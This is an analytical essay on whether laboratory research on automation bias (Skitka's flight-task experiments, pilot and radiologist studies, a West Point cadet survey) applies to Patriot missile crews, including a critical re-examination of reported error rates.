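# How far laboratory findings on automation bias apply to combat operators

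## What the experiments measure and what an air-defense crew does

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. Psychologists began to study it in the 1990s, mostly with airline cockpits in mind, and most of their evidence comes from laboratory experiments. In these experiments, students or other civilians work alone on a simulated task for about an hour, with an aid that is usually right. They tend to miss what the aid misses, and they sometimes follow it when it is wrong.

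Armed forces now give many operators software that detects, labels and ranks possible targets. Air-defense crews depend on it heavily. They watch for aircraft and missiles on displays and decide whether to fire at them. If a crew relied on this software the way the students relied on their aid, it could shoot down a friendly aircraft or let an attack through. But soldiers train for the job, work in teams and know that lives depend on them, so findings about students may not hold for them.

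### The basic terms

In *Automation*, a final report to NASA on five studies, Skitka distinguished two kinds of error that automation bias can produce. An omission error is a failure to notice or act on a problem because the automation did not flag it. For example, if a cruise missile approaches at low altitude and the software lists it as a low-priority unknown, an operator who looks only at objects marked as threats will overlook it. A commission error is following a wrong automated recommendation even though other available information contradicts it. For example, the software might label a friendly fighter as an incoming missile, and the operator might fire even though the object's speed and route fit a fighter returning to base.

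Automation complacency means checking an automated system less often than its reliability and the stakes warrant. An operator who has seen no false alarm for months may stop asking why the software labeled an object as it did. Drawing on more than 35 years of work with the US Army's Patriot missile system, Hawley (2017) wrote in *Patriot Wars* that long stretches of successful operation lead crews to skip checks they would otherwise make.

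Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is the rejection of automated advice that is correct or better than one's own judgment. In a mass ballistic missile attack, a crew might run out of time because it insists on approving every shot by hand, even though the software has sorted the attack correctly. Hawley warned of this as the "flip side" of over-trust. It is harder to document from combat than over-trust. In *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* (2017), a study for the US Army, Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings knew of no case in recent American combat in which a crew's decision had let a hostile weapon through.

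Researchers can count omission and commission errors only when the aid fails. They measure complacency by how often a person looks at other information, so an operator can be complacent for years without making either kind of error.

### The standard experiment

Most laboratory work on automation bias follows the design of *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), which compared people with and without an aid. Eighty undergraduates took part for course credit, each alone in a cubicle with a computer, a joystick and a box of buttons. The screen showed a simplified flight task in four parts. In one corner, the student used the joystick to keep a moving target centered. In another, a map showed the student's aircraft passing colored waypoints, and the student had to press the matching button at each one. A third corner held gauges, and when one entered its red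 zone, the student had ten seconds to press the right button.

For 40 of the students, the fourth corner displayed messages from an "automated monitoring aid", which announced each event and recommended a response. The other 40 received no messages and had to watch the map and gauges themselves. After two five-minute practice runs, everyone completed eight trials of a little over eight minutes each, with 100 events in all.

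The experimenters planted twelve failures among those events. In six, the aid gave no message although a waypoint or gauge called for a response, and in the other six it recommended something that the map or gauges contradicted. The experimenters had told the aided students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the other instruments were always accurate. A student who checked could always find the right answer on the screen, so a wrong response could be scored as an error rather than a reasonable guess.

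Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). The aided students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations (65%). Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one followed none. Aviation Today reported the percentages in parentheses when the paper came out.

In the first of these results, the extra misses came from having the aid. The unaided students came from the same pool, read the same gauges and had the same modest reason to try, and they caught nearly everything. Hard-to-read gauges or bored students not trying therefore cannot explain the difference.

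The 65% rate of commission errors has no such comparison, because a student without an aid has no wrong recommendation to follow. A human adviser with the same record might have misled the students just as often, but the experiment did not test this.

The aided students relied heavily on the aid even though they underestimated it. When asked afterwards, they thought it had announced about 81% of events, but it had announced 94%. Students who agreed that the aid let them offload responsibility made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66).

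The aid also improved performance overall. In their 1999 paper, Skitka and colleagues reported 88.67 correct responses over all 100 events with the aid and 83.68 without it. On the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, the figures were 83.03 and 71.85. The abstract's statement that unaided participants outperformed aided ones is true only of the events on which the aid failed.

### One engagement in a Patriot battery

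Patriot is a surface-to-air missile system that the US Army has used since 1984 against aircraft and, in later versions, ballistic missiles. During a battle, the only part of a firing battery with people in it is the engagement control station, a shelter on the back of a truck. Graves and colleagues described its crew of three. The tactical control officer, usually a lieutenant or warrant officer, runs the crew and decides whether to fire. The tactical control assistant, normally a sergeant, works the second console and presses the switch that launches a missile. A communications operator handles reports and keeps the log.

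An engagement begins when the radar detects an object and the software turns the returns into a track, a symbol on the display with a speed, altitude and heading. Omission errors can occur at this step. If the radar does not detect an aircraft, or the software gives its track no priority, the crew may still learn of it from other radars over a data link or from a voice message. A crew that waits for its own display to show a threat will miss those cues. If no other source has the information, the miss is a sensor failure rather than an operator error.

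The software next classifies the track as an aircraft, cruise missile, ballistic missile or other type of object. Hawley called the engagement software "brittle", meaning unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations, which are common in the crowded airspace where Patriot works. If the classification is wrong, the crew can make a commission error by acting on it. A wrong classification preceded each of the two incidents in 2003 in which Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft.

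The crew must separately determine whose object it is. The main electronic aid is identification friend or foe (IFF), which sends a coded query to an aircraft's transponder. A valid reply marks the aircraft as friendly. The lack of a reply proves little, because a friendly transponder may be broken, switched off or set to the wrong code. The display still shows the result as a label, such as friend, unknown or hostile, and an operator who reads "unknown" as "probably hostile" is inferring more than the evidence supports.

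Graves and colleagues noted that crews engage ballistic missiles and air-to-surface missiles on classification alone, since there is no friendly pilot to identify. The rule makes sense for a real missile, but if the software has mistaken a friendly aircraft for one, the rule removes the identity check, which is the check most likely to save the pilot.

The crew now assesses the track. It can compare the label with the object's speed and path, the published plan of friendly flights and air corridors, and reports from battalion headquarters. This is verification, which means checking an automated output against independent information before acting on it, and it corresponds to the students' glance at the gauges. A complacent crew skips this step and passes on whatever the software produced. Algorithm aversion can also cause an error here, by leading a crew to reject a correct label. White's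 Air Force news article, *Patriot Missile Soldiers maintain, train to isolate air threats*, quotes a tactical control officer as saying that operators have "as little as 30 seconds" to decide.

Standing orders determine how much evidence the crew needs before it fires. The crew may fire at any target not positively identified as friendly under "weapons free", only at targets that meet the criteria for hostile under "weapons tight", and only in self-defense or on a formal order under "weapons hold". A missing IFF reply can therefore be enough to permit a launch under "weapons free" but not under "weapons tight". Headquarters above the battery also control most engagements of aircraft, and Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Air Force kept the authority over Patriot shots.

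The last step depends on the operating mode. In semi-automatic mode nothing fires until an operator authorizes it, so operators make commission errors much as laboratory participants did, by accepting a wrong recommendation and pressing a button. In automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it, so an operator can follow a wrong recommendation by doing nothing. Skitka and her colleagues scored commission errors from button presses, so their 65% figure does not directly apply when agreement is the default and disagreement takes effort. The crew can still abort a missile in flight if it realizes the mistake within seconds.

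### What it would take for the findings to carry over

External validity is the degree to which a result holds for other people, tasks, outcomes and settings than those studied. Researchers often invoke it loosely, as a general worry that laboratories are artificial. Egami and Hartman (2023), in *Elements of External Validity*, made the idea precise enough to use. They start from the effect that an experiment measures, the average difference in an outcome *Y* with a treatment (*T* = 1) and without it (*T* = 0), for a sample *P* in a setting *c*:

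$$E_{P}\,[\,Y(T=1,\,c) - Y(T=0,\,c)\,]$$

In the flight experiment the treatment is the aid, the outcome is the number of unannounced events missed, and the effect is 2.44 minus 0.18, or 2.26 extra misses out of six. What one wants to know is the corresponding quantity for the case of interest, which asterisks mark:

$$E_{P^*}\,[\,Y^*(T^*=1,\,c^*) - Y^*(T^*=0,\,c^*)\,]$$

Each asterisk marks a possible difference between the experiment and its target. The population changes from undergraduates to Patriot operators. The treatment changes from a message box to classification and identification software, the outcome from missed gauges to missed threats and wrongful launches, and the setting from a cubicle to a shelter in a war zone. On this account, an experiment can be externally valid only for a stated target.

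The last term of the second formula describes a crew working without the automation. No such Patriot crew exists, because the radar and its software detect and classify tracks in both operating modes. Investigators can establish that a crew followed a wrong label, but they cannot observe what the same crew would have done with no label. Accident reports therefore cannot replace the experiments, however artificial the experiments are.

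Egami and Hartman explain that researchers can reweight an experiment's data to match another population only if the relevant characteristic varies within the experiment. For example, they can reweight a sample with too many young people to represent an older population if it includes some older people. Otherwise, they need outside evidence about how the characteristic changes the effect. All 80 students worked alone, for about an hour, with nothing at stake, so researchers cannot use their data to determine what a crew, a six-month deployment or the prospect of killing an allied pilot would have changed.

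A laboratory finding may tell us the direction of an effect in combat, its size, or both. The direction is whether operators with an automated aid miss more of what the aid misses than they would without it, and the size is how much more they miss. Egami and Hartman call generalizing the direction sign-generalization and generalizing the size effect-generalization. Sign-generalization needs much weaker assumptions. An army needs only the direction to decide whether to warn its crews about automation bias, but it needs the size to decide how much to automate.

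In the flight experiment, the aid added about 11 correct responses over the 88 events it handled properly and lost about 6 over the 12 it mishandled. If those rates stayed constant, the aid would no longer produce a net gain once it failed on roughly one event in five. A smaller bias would raise that threshold. The calculation also treats all errors as equal, which is acceptable for monitoring gauges but not for identifying aircraft.

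Five differences between the laboratory and the control station could change the direction or size of the effect. First, the students had ten minutes of practice, while the enlisted operators who launch Patriot missiles take a course of almost 20 weeks, according to the Fort Sill Tribune's *MOS 14E* (2019).

The task also differs in what the aid does and what counts as an error. The students could check their aid against instruments that were always right, but a Patriot crew has no check that reliable.

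A third difference is that a wrong launch can kill a friendly aircrew, while the students faced no consequences for pressing a wrong button. The experiment also lasted a little over an hour, with the aid failing about once every five and a half minutes, whereas operators work eight-hour shifts and may go months without seeing a serious failure.

The fifth difference is teamwork. Each student worked alone, but three people share the Patriot shelter and answer to a higher headquarters. Skitka had already begun testing pairs of students to see whether a second person helps.

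## Three views on whether the findings carry over

Researchers disagree about how these five differences affect automation bias. Some trace the errors to limits of attention that soldiers share with students, and expect crews to make these errors at least as often as students do. Others expect military training and institutions to reduce the errors, which would mean that experiments on students and the public overstate the danger. A third group doubts that "bias" and "complacency" explain anything, and looks for the cause in the equipment and in the organizations that buy and run it.

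### The errors come from attention

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research on automation complacency and automation bias and concluded that the two overlap and that attention plays a central role in each. They found that both occur in novices and experts, and that practice did little to reduce either. If they are right, a Patriot operator's experience offers little protection.

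An operator with several tasks has to keep choosing where to look next, mostly without thinking about it. Rechecking a display that has always been right rarely turns up anything useful, while looking at an unread message or a new track might, so the operator's attention drifts away from the automated task. When the operator checks less and nothing goes wrong, the habit of checking less grows stronger. Some commission errors start the same way, because the operator never looks at the evidence against the label. In others, the operator may look at the evidence but give it too little weight. Parasuraman and Manzey found little evidence on which of the two is more common.

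Professional pilots have made commission errors in simulators. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, describe a 1992 study by Mosier and colleagues in which an automated checklist told pilots, during a simulated engine fire, to shut down the engine that was not burning. Three-quarters of them did so, compared with a quarter of pilots using a traditional checklist. The flight experiment on students had no such comparison for commission errors.

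Experience seems to have no consistent effect on the strength of automation bias. When Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists wrong computer advice on mammograms, accuracy fell at every level of experience, and less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow the advice. But in a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues, experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones.

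There are also reasons to expect worse results in the field than in the laboratory. Lyell and Coiera's 2016 review, quoted in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), reported that people made significantly more automation bias errors with a constantly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Serious failures can be much rarer in air defense than they were in the flight experiment, and a crew has more to monitor than four corners of a screen.

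The operator's job may also have changed. Bode and Watts argue that the operator's role in air defense has shrunk as automation has grown. According to Kahn and colleagues, other scholars warn that decision-support software could turn operators from active decision-makers into passive recipients of its output. An operator who mostly approves what the software proposes gets little practice at judging a track unaided, and needs that skill most when the software is wrong.

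This evidence supports the direction of the effect better than its size. Parasuraman and Manzey themselves say that complacency and bias depend on the person, the situation and the automation together. For example, bias tends to grow when an aid recommends a specific action, and it varies with workload, time limits and accountability. "Practice" in a laboratory usually means more trials of the same task, which is a poor substitute for months of instruction in how a system fails.

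### Training and institutions change the result

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, political scientists who study how armed forces use AI, take seriously the possibility that officers are more prone to automation bias than civilians. Officers work under pressure to decide fast. They may also be so aware of their own limits that they rely too much on a machine that is supposed to be accurate, and the average officer may lack the technical knowledge to see where it will fail.

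The case for the opposite result rests on the education and motivation of cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. Every cadet, including those who study English or political science, learns the basics of AI, along with military technology, decision-making and responsible use. Cadets also have a personal reason to learn, since they will become Army officers and can expect to use such systems when lives are at stake. Members of the public who answer a survey about identifying targets have no comparable reason to care how the software goes wrong.

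On this view, military training should produce calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how good the system is. An officer who simply distrusted the system would make fewer commission errors but would also reject correct advice. Because that training emphasizes the use of decision-support systems, Kahn and colleagues predicted that cadets would show less algorithm aversion than civilians, whether or not they showed less automation bias. In their survey experiment, 236 cadets showed better-calibrated trust than civilians of similar age and education. The comparison does not show which part of the cadets' background made the difference, and the researchers say they cannot prove that training did.

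A related argument concerns organizations more than individuals. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) compared how the Army manages Patriot with how the Navy manages Aegis, a shipboard air-defense system. They described the Army's approach as a bias towards the system and the Navy's as a bias towards the human. They argued that organizations can use the same technology very differently because they choose their own doctrine, procedures, training and certification.

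If so, a laboratory error rate has no fixed relation to a crew's error rate, which will depend on whether the army rewards questions about a doubtful label or teaches crews to trust the software. An army must train its crews well for this argument to support the claim that student samples overstate the danger, and Hawley's account of Patriot crews skipping checks gives reason to doubt that this always happens.

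Explaining why a system makes errors can also backfire. In a study by Dzindolet and colleagues that Jovchevski and colleagues discuss, participants learned that an automated aid had made twice as many errors as they had, but an explanation of why it might err still raised their trust in it. A course on the weaknesses of classification software could have the same effect, unless crews also practice catching its mistakes.

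### "Bias" is the wrong diagnosis

Moray and Inagaki objected in 2000 that no one can call a crew complacent without knowing how often the crew should have checked. An operator with ten tracks on the display cannot examine all of them continuously. Even a perfect schedule will miss something that happens between checks, so a missed signal does not show that the operator checked too little.

A simple calculation illustrates the difficulty. Let *p* be the chance that the software has mislabeled a track, *d* the chance that a check would reveal the mistake, *L* the cost of acting on it, and *c* the cost of the check, mainly the time it takes from other tracks. A check is worthwhile when

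$$p \cdot d \cdot L > c$$

Suppose a check always reveals the mistake (*d* = 1). If the software errs on 12% of tracks, as the students' aid did on events, a check is worthwhile when a mistake does more than about eight times as much harm as the check. If it errs on one track in 10,000, the mistake must do more than 10,000 times as much harm. Killing a friendly pilot may well be that harmful. But during a missile attack, spending ten seconds on one track may let another missile through, so *c* can also be enormous. An investigator who calls a crew complacent is implicitly assuming values for all four quantities.

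Bagheri and Jamieson tried to supply the missing standard in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (2004). They modeled the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, assigned penalties to departures from it, and applied the model to data from an earlier experiment. Participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently, but they became more efficient over time, which does not fit the explanation that complacency caused their poor monitoring. In this model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, whereas the simple calculation above implies less checking as reliability rises. So even a standard from a formal model depends on how the modeler represents the task and its penalties.

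SKYbrary's *Complacency*, an entry in an online aviation safety reference, adds that whether someone detects a signal depends on how clearly it stands out and how much evidence the person wants before acting. A crew might check a track as often as it should and still miss a faint sign that the label is wrong. In that case, a clearer display would help more than checking more often. Moray and Inagaki, quoted in an article on complacency by the consultancy Aerossurance, wrote that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

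Dekker and Hollnagel went further in *Human factors and folk models* (2004), with complacency as their main example. A folk model, in their sense, is a popular explanation that replaces one broad label with another and never breaks it down into things that someone could measure. To say that an operator missed a track through complacency gives "operator error" a new name. Such explanations also resist disproof, and people stretch them to situations they were never meant to cover. In *The danger of losing situation awareness* (2015), Dekker repeated a warning by the psychologist John Flach about circular reasoning: an investigator blames a loss of situation awareness on complacency, and then cites the loss as proof of complacency. (Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening around them.)

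Dekker also wrote that Moray and Inagaki had shown complacency to be "nonsense". That overstates their argument, since they accept that someone could establish a standard and show that an operator fell short of it.

In 2008 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended the concepts of situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation against the charge of folk modeling. They argued that researchers can measure each concept through behavior, physiological signals and self-reports, and can add computational models. They also held that the concepts are distinct from performance, which answers the charge of circularity, and that evidence can disprove claims about them.

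The reply is persuasive on trust and workload but less so on complacency, which was Dekker and Hollnagel's main example and is not one of the three concepts. Trust may be measurable, but deciding that an operator trusted too much or checked too little still requires a standard.

The critique is weaker against the experiments than against accident reports. Skitka and colleagues found that students with an aid missed far more events than students without one, and they could measure this without inferring anyone's state of mind. That difference needs an explanation, whatever we call it. An accident report offers no such comparison, and it is much more tempting to reason backwards from the outcome.

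Dekker and Hollnagel proposed that researchers focus less on uncertain states of mind and more on the characteristics of performance. For a Patriot crew, that could mean recording which information operators open, in what order, and how long they have to decide. Two decades later, in *The ironies of human factors* (2024), they objected more broadly to treating people as components of work systems. Ding, in the *Texas National Security Review* (2024/25), traces military accidents to how armed forces acquire software and to problems of feedback. If Patriot software mislabels aircraft, an investigator taking this approach will ask whether crews had reported the fault and what the developers did about it.

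### Two accounts of automation bias

Researchers disagree about what automation bias is, and the answer affects how much training could help. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish a cognitive-heuristic account, in which people use the automated output as a shortcut because checking takes effort, from an overtrust account, in which people believe the system is better than it is.

Overtrust looks easier for an army to fix than the tendency to save effort, since instruction and experience can change beliefs, while saving effort is a more general human habit. But the accounts overlap, as Parasuraman and Manzey gave attention the central role and still described complacency and bias as responses that overtrust induces.

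Which account fits may depend on how much effort a check takes. In early work by Skitka and colleagues, all the relevant information was easy to see, and a belief that computers make better decisions strongly predicted whether participants followed wrong advice. In a 2000 study they found only a weak relation, and argued that vigilance and effort matter more when information is harder to obtain. In a Patriot shelter, much of the evidence that a label is wrong is hard to obtain, such as a flight plan or a report from another headquarters. A crew could therefore have accurate beliefs about its software and still fail to check it.

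Jovchevski and colleagues also separate weak from strong automation bias. In the weak form, a person follows the system without looking at available evidence against it, while in the strong form, the person follows it despite having looked at that evidence. They find an example of the strong form in a 2025 experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumor cells in images, first alone and then with advice from an AI system. In 67 of 560 estimates, the experts adopted advice that contradicted their own assessment. This improved the result 29 times, but 38 times (7% of all estimates) they gave up a correct assessment for a wrong one. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

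One can object that the experts were behaving rationally. Someone who is unsure of an estimate should give some weight to the answer of a system that has usually been right, even though this will sometimes make the estimate worse. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that low confidence is not enough to justify deferring, because trust is excessive when it exceeds what the system's abilities warrant. For example, a loan officer's low confidence would not excuse deferring to a usually accurate scoring system about an applicant with an irregular income if the officer knew the system had seen few such applicants.

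This works for the loan officer, who knew of a specific weakness, but it is less convincing for the pathologists. They made 38 bad reversals and 29 good ones, which suggests that they gave the advice too much weight overall, but any single reversal may have been reasonable at the time. For air defense, the comparable question may be whether a crew knew that its software did badly with the kind of track in front of it.

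A trust game experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) provides better evidence that the source of the advice matters. Participants judged from a player's past choices whether the player would cooperate, and some then received advice to cooperate. Among those who had judged the player very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% cooperated when the advice was labeled as coming from an AI. The same advice had no significant effect when it was attributed to a human expert.

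Jovchevski and colleagues define automation bias narrowly, which brings them close to Moray and Inagaki. They count an error as automation bias only if the operator could have recognized the contrary evidence with the effort and expertise that the role demands. If workload or bad design puts that evidence out of practical reach, they attribute the error to those conditions instead. They also exclude deference that institutions produce. In one survey, for example, Canadian judges and lawyers preferred to use risk-assessment software that many of them considered unreliable, because it reduced their own professional risk. A crew that fires on a wrong label may therefore have shown automation bias, lacked time to check, or followed the label because its superiors expected it to.

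### What each view predicts

None of these researchers has published predictions for all five differences between the laboratory and the control station, but their arguments imply the following.

| Difference | If attention causes the errors | If training and institutions change the result | If "bias" is the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Trained operators err in the same direction as students, perhaps as often. | Well-trained operators err less than students, and badly trained ones may not. | Different crews make similar errors on the same equipment. |
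| Task | Errors rise with competing tasks and with a more reliable aid. | Crews catch the kinds of failure they have practiced. | Errors rise where the display hides contrary evidence, and fall when developers fix it. |
| Stakes | Danger may prompt more checks, but it cannot remove the limits of attention. | Operators who expect lives to depend on the system learn its faults and check more. | Danger changes little if the crew has no practical way to check. |
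| Time | Checking declines over a long run without failures. | Regular drills keep up the habit of checking. | Operators learn where to look, and less checking may be a sensible adjustment. |
| Teamwork | A second person who watches the same display adds little. | Clear roles and a duty to challenge doubtful labels catch more errors. | A crew catches only what its displays and communications let it see. |

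The attention view would lose support if a group of trained operators missed no more with the aid than without it, even when the aid failed rarely and without warning. Researchers cannot make this comparison in combat, but they could in a simulator by hiding the software's labels from some crews and showing them to others.

The training view would be hard to defend if fully trained crews made as many errors as untrained people on the same realistic task. It would also be weaker if crews caught only the failures they had rehearsed, because they would then be no better prepared than students for a new kind of failure in combat.

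If operators had time, a clear display and easy access to the contrary evidence, and still followed a wrong label more often than the same advice from a person, those who reject the diagnosis would have to explain why. Klingbeil and colleagues observed something close to this in their game. A test with air-defense operators would also need a standard for how much weight the label deserved, or Moray and Inagaki's objection would apply again.

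## Whether students and civilians can stand in for trained operators

Kahn and colleagues gave West Point cadets and young civilians the same aircraft-identification test, and the cadets followed wrong advice from an AI system less than half as often. If military education explains the gap, experiments on students and the public overstate the danger that trained operators will follow wrong advice. But the cadets were also much better at identifying aircraft, which could explain the gap instead. And because everyone had to identify the aircraft before seeing any advice, the test shows little about operators who accept a system's label without looking for themselves. Several smaller studies offer some evidence on how working pilots, drone operators and special operations soldiers treat automated advice, but none counted how often they followed a wrong label.

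### The aircraft-identification test

The test comes from a 2022 survey of about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, argued that the public could stand in for the military in identifying aircraft. They saw no reason to expect military personnel to do it differently in a real crisis, since the work falls to fairly junior personnel, not senior officials.

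In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the test with 236 cadets. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The two groups' average ages were about 22 and 23.

Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. A guide showed them three features to compare: wing taper, wing tip shape and tail shape. They first practiced on five pictures with no time limit, nothing hidden and immediate feedback. They then judged ten test pictures, five easier and five harder, with a time limit of ten or seven seconds. Part of each aircraft in the test pictures was hard to see, and in the harder trials one of the three features could be completely hidden.

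After the participant answered, a recommendation appeared from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", described either as extensively tested and trained for the task or as still in testing and training. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right or wrong. These three variations made eight conditions, in which participants saw a reminder of their first answer and could keep it or switch. In a ninth condition, participants read that their team could not reach them, received no advice, and could not change their answer.

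Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias only on the easier trials, because participants could check the AI's advice against the picture in those trials. They counted switching to a wrong answer on the AI's advice as automation bias, and failing to follow correct advice as algorithm aversion.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easier trials in the analysis | 516 | 1,592 |
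| Followed wrong AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Coded as rejecting correct AI advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Predicted rate of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

### What the percentages count

The trial totals for both cadets and civilians appear to include trials in which the AI was right, when nobody could have followed wrong advice. The 3.9% is therefore probably not a cadet's chance of following wrong advice. The 236 cadets completed five easier trials each, or 1,180 in all. Four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so about 524 of those trials should have included it, close to the 516 in the analysis. The same calculation for the civilians gives 1,560, close to 1,592.

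About half of the trials should have included wrong advice. On that basis, the cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of about 258 such trials (7.8%) and the civilians in 143 of about 796 (18.0%). These figures nearly match the last row of the table, which comes from a regression that Kahn and colleagues ran on wrong-advice trials alone. The 95% confidence intervals were 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for civilians. The relevant figures for how often people follow a wrong label are 8% and 18%, and the cadets' rate is still less than half the civilians'.

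A more serious problem is that most of the rejections counted as algorithm aversion were probably trials in which the cadet already agreed with the AI. Kahn and colleagues defined following advice as switching to match it, so a cadet whose first answer was right could not count as following correct advice. They coded 229 of the cadets' roughly 258 trials with correct advice as rejections. For all 229 to be real rejections, the cadets would have had to misidentify the aircraft at first in at least 89% of those trials, but they had identified 77% correctly in practice.

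If each group was as accurate in the easier trials as in practice, the cadets would have started about 59 of their correct-advice trials with a wrong answer, and they switched in about 29, or half. The civilians would have started about 382 with a wrong answer, and they switched in about 78, or a fifth. These shares are only rough estimates because the test trials were harder than practice. Kahn and colleagues treated the similar 45% figures as evidence against their prediction that cadets would show less algorithm aversion, but the figures do not support that conclusion, and the prediction may well have been right.

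### Other explanations for the gap

The civilians scored 52% in practice, which is about what guessing would produce with two possible answers. They had unlimited time, clear pictures and feedback, so many of them may not have understood the task or may not have been trying. People who are guessing have no evidence of their own to weigh against the advice, so if they switch to a wrong answer, they have not ignored evidence they could read. Jovchevski and colleagues proposed a narrow definition of automation bias, which requires that the person could have recognized the contrary evidence. Under that definition, some of the civilians' errors may not be automation bias.

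Kahn and colleagues addressed part of this objection by adjusting their regression for practice accuracy, knowledge and experience of AI, attitudes to AI, age and sex. After this adjustment, the odds that a cadet followed wrong advice were still about 60% lower than a civilian's. Practice accuracy had no significant effect.

Five practice pictures measure skill poorly, so the adjustment will leave some of the real difference in skill in place. A person who guesses every time will get three or more right half the time, so many guessers look moderately skilled in the data. In the full nine-country sample, Horowitz and Kahn found that people who got every practice picture wrong later switched in more than 25% of trials with AI advice, while those with perfect scores switched in 18%. This difference is modest, so skill as measured here would account for only a small part of the gap between cadets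 and civilians. It is unclear how much a better measure would explain.

Another possible explanation is that cadets know more about AI. They scored 0.41 on an index of AI background that runs from 0 to 1, against 0.25 for the civilians. Thirty-three cadets (14%) answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, compared with only 25 of the original 9,000 respondents. West Point's teaching may explain some of this difference, and some of it arose because chatbots such as ChatGPT came into wide use between the two surveys. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge the cadets' greater exposure but argue that the comparison is still valid because identifying an aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology. Their argument holds for matching wing shapes, but less clearly for deciding whether to believe an algorithm.

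Yet AI background did not predict errors in the regression either. If cadets did better because they had learned how AI fails, people with more AI knowledge should make fewer errors within each group. The result counts equally against AI education and the three-year gap as explanations, but doesn't rule out either. Horowitz and Kahn had found a curve in the larger sample: the predicted chance of switching answers on AI advice was 20% for people with the least AI background, rose to 25%, then fell to 16% for those with the most. A regression that fits a straight line can miss such a pattern.

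The cadets may also have tried harder than the survey panel members. The director of a required international relations course invited 529 cadets to take the survey, and 236 volunteered and completed it. They received a bonus worth 0.1% of the course points and took a median of 12 minutes. Neither group faced a consequence for calling a friendly aircraft hostile, but the future officers may have found the exercise more interesting. If so, the gap between the groups partly reflects how much effort each put into the survey.

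Another possibility is that cadets change their minds less often than civilians. Kahn and colleagues reported that cadets switched in 6.5% of trials and civilians in 11.6%, whatever the advice. (The paper's summary tables give rates about twice as high, 14% and 23%, but the ratio is similar.) Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference in either group. Cadets switched in 6.5% of trials with an AI and 6.1% with a human, and civilians in 12.1% and 11.1%, and neither difference was statistically significant. The test therefore gives little evidence that either group deferred to a machine because it was a machine.

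The description of the adviser did affect the cadets. They switched in 8.5% of trials when they read that it had been through extensive testing, and in 4.6% when they read that it was still in testing. Civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues see this as evidence of calibrated trust, and it is a sensible way to treat an unfamiliar system. In this experiment, however, the advice was equally likely to be wrong under either description. The cadets were responding to a claim about the system, and the experiment could not show whether they would have noticed that the claim was false. A Patriot crew that trusts its software because the Army has certified it is similarly relying on a claim about the system.

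The advice was also random, so on a question with two answers it was right half the time and contained no information. The best policy was to ignore it, and a group that seldom switched its answers, even out of stubbornness, would look good on such a test. Real classification software is right far more often, and an operator who kept to a first impression against it would often be wrong.

Even if training explains the whole gap, West Point may be an unusual case. Horowitz said in Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The cadets had not yet been commissioned as officers or run a tactical display through a night shift. Kahn and colleagues call for similar tests on sergeants, such as those who launch Patriot missiles, and on officers from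 other services and people later in their careers.

### Whom experienced operators believe

Several studies had an automated source and a human source disagree and recorded which one people chose. Marchand, Maille and colleagues (2024), in *Confiance et biais d’automatisation*, tested 37 student military pilots in France, aged 20 to 28, and 37 fighter pilots and navigators, aged 29 to 46. Everyone in the older group had flown real close air support missions, which are attacks on ground targets near friendly troops. All 74 participants were men.

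Each participant made 64 choices in a simulated mission of this kind. A screen showed a description of the target and two satellite images of different places that both fitted it. One image came from a controller, a soldier who guides the aircraft from the ground, and the other from an autonomous drone with AI. Each source had a stated reliability of 20%, 50%, 70% or 90%. The participant had five seconds to click on one of the images.

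Experienced aircrew and students both mostly chose the image from the source stated to be more reliable. When that was the controller, the aircrew chose the controller's image 89% of the time and the students 76%. When it was the AI, the aircrew chose the AI's image 72% of the time and the students 63%. When the two sources were equally reliable, the aircrew chose the controller's image 71% of the time and the students 60%. The groups differed significantly only when the controller was more reliable.

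Marchand and colleagues had predicted the opposite, that older and more expert aircrew would favor the AI. They concluded that automation bias was absent from their experiment. That is correct under their definition, which includes preferring an automated source to a human one. But they had selected pairs of images that people were equally likely to pick, so the advice could not be right or wrong. The experiment therefore shows which source people trust when they cannot check the advice, but not whether an expert would have overlooked a mistake.

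It also does not isolate expertise, because the older group differed from the students in age, rank and having worked with real controllers. Some of the preference for the human may come from knowing what a good controller can do. The difference between the groups at equal reliability also fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.08), so it may be due to chance.

For an air-defense crew, the nearest equivalent is a display label that conflicts with a voice report from headquarters. The French results suggest that experienced people would not automatically trust the display over the report. But the report would still have to reach them in time, and it could also be wrong.

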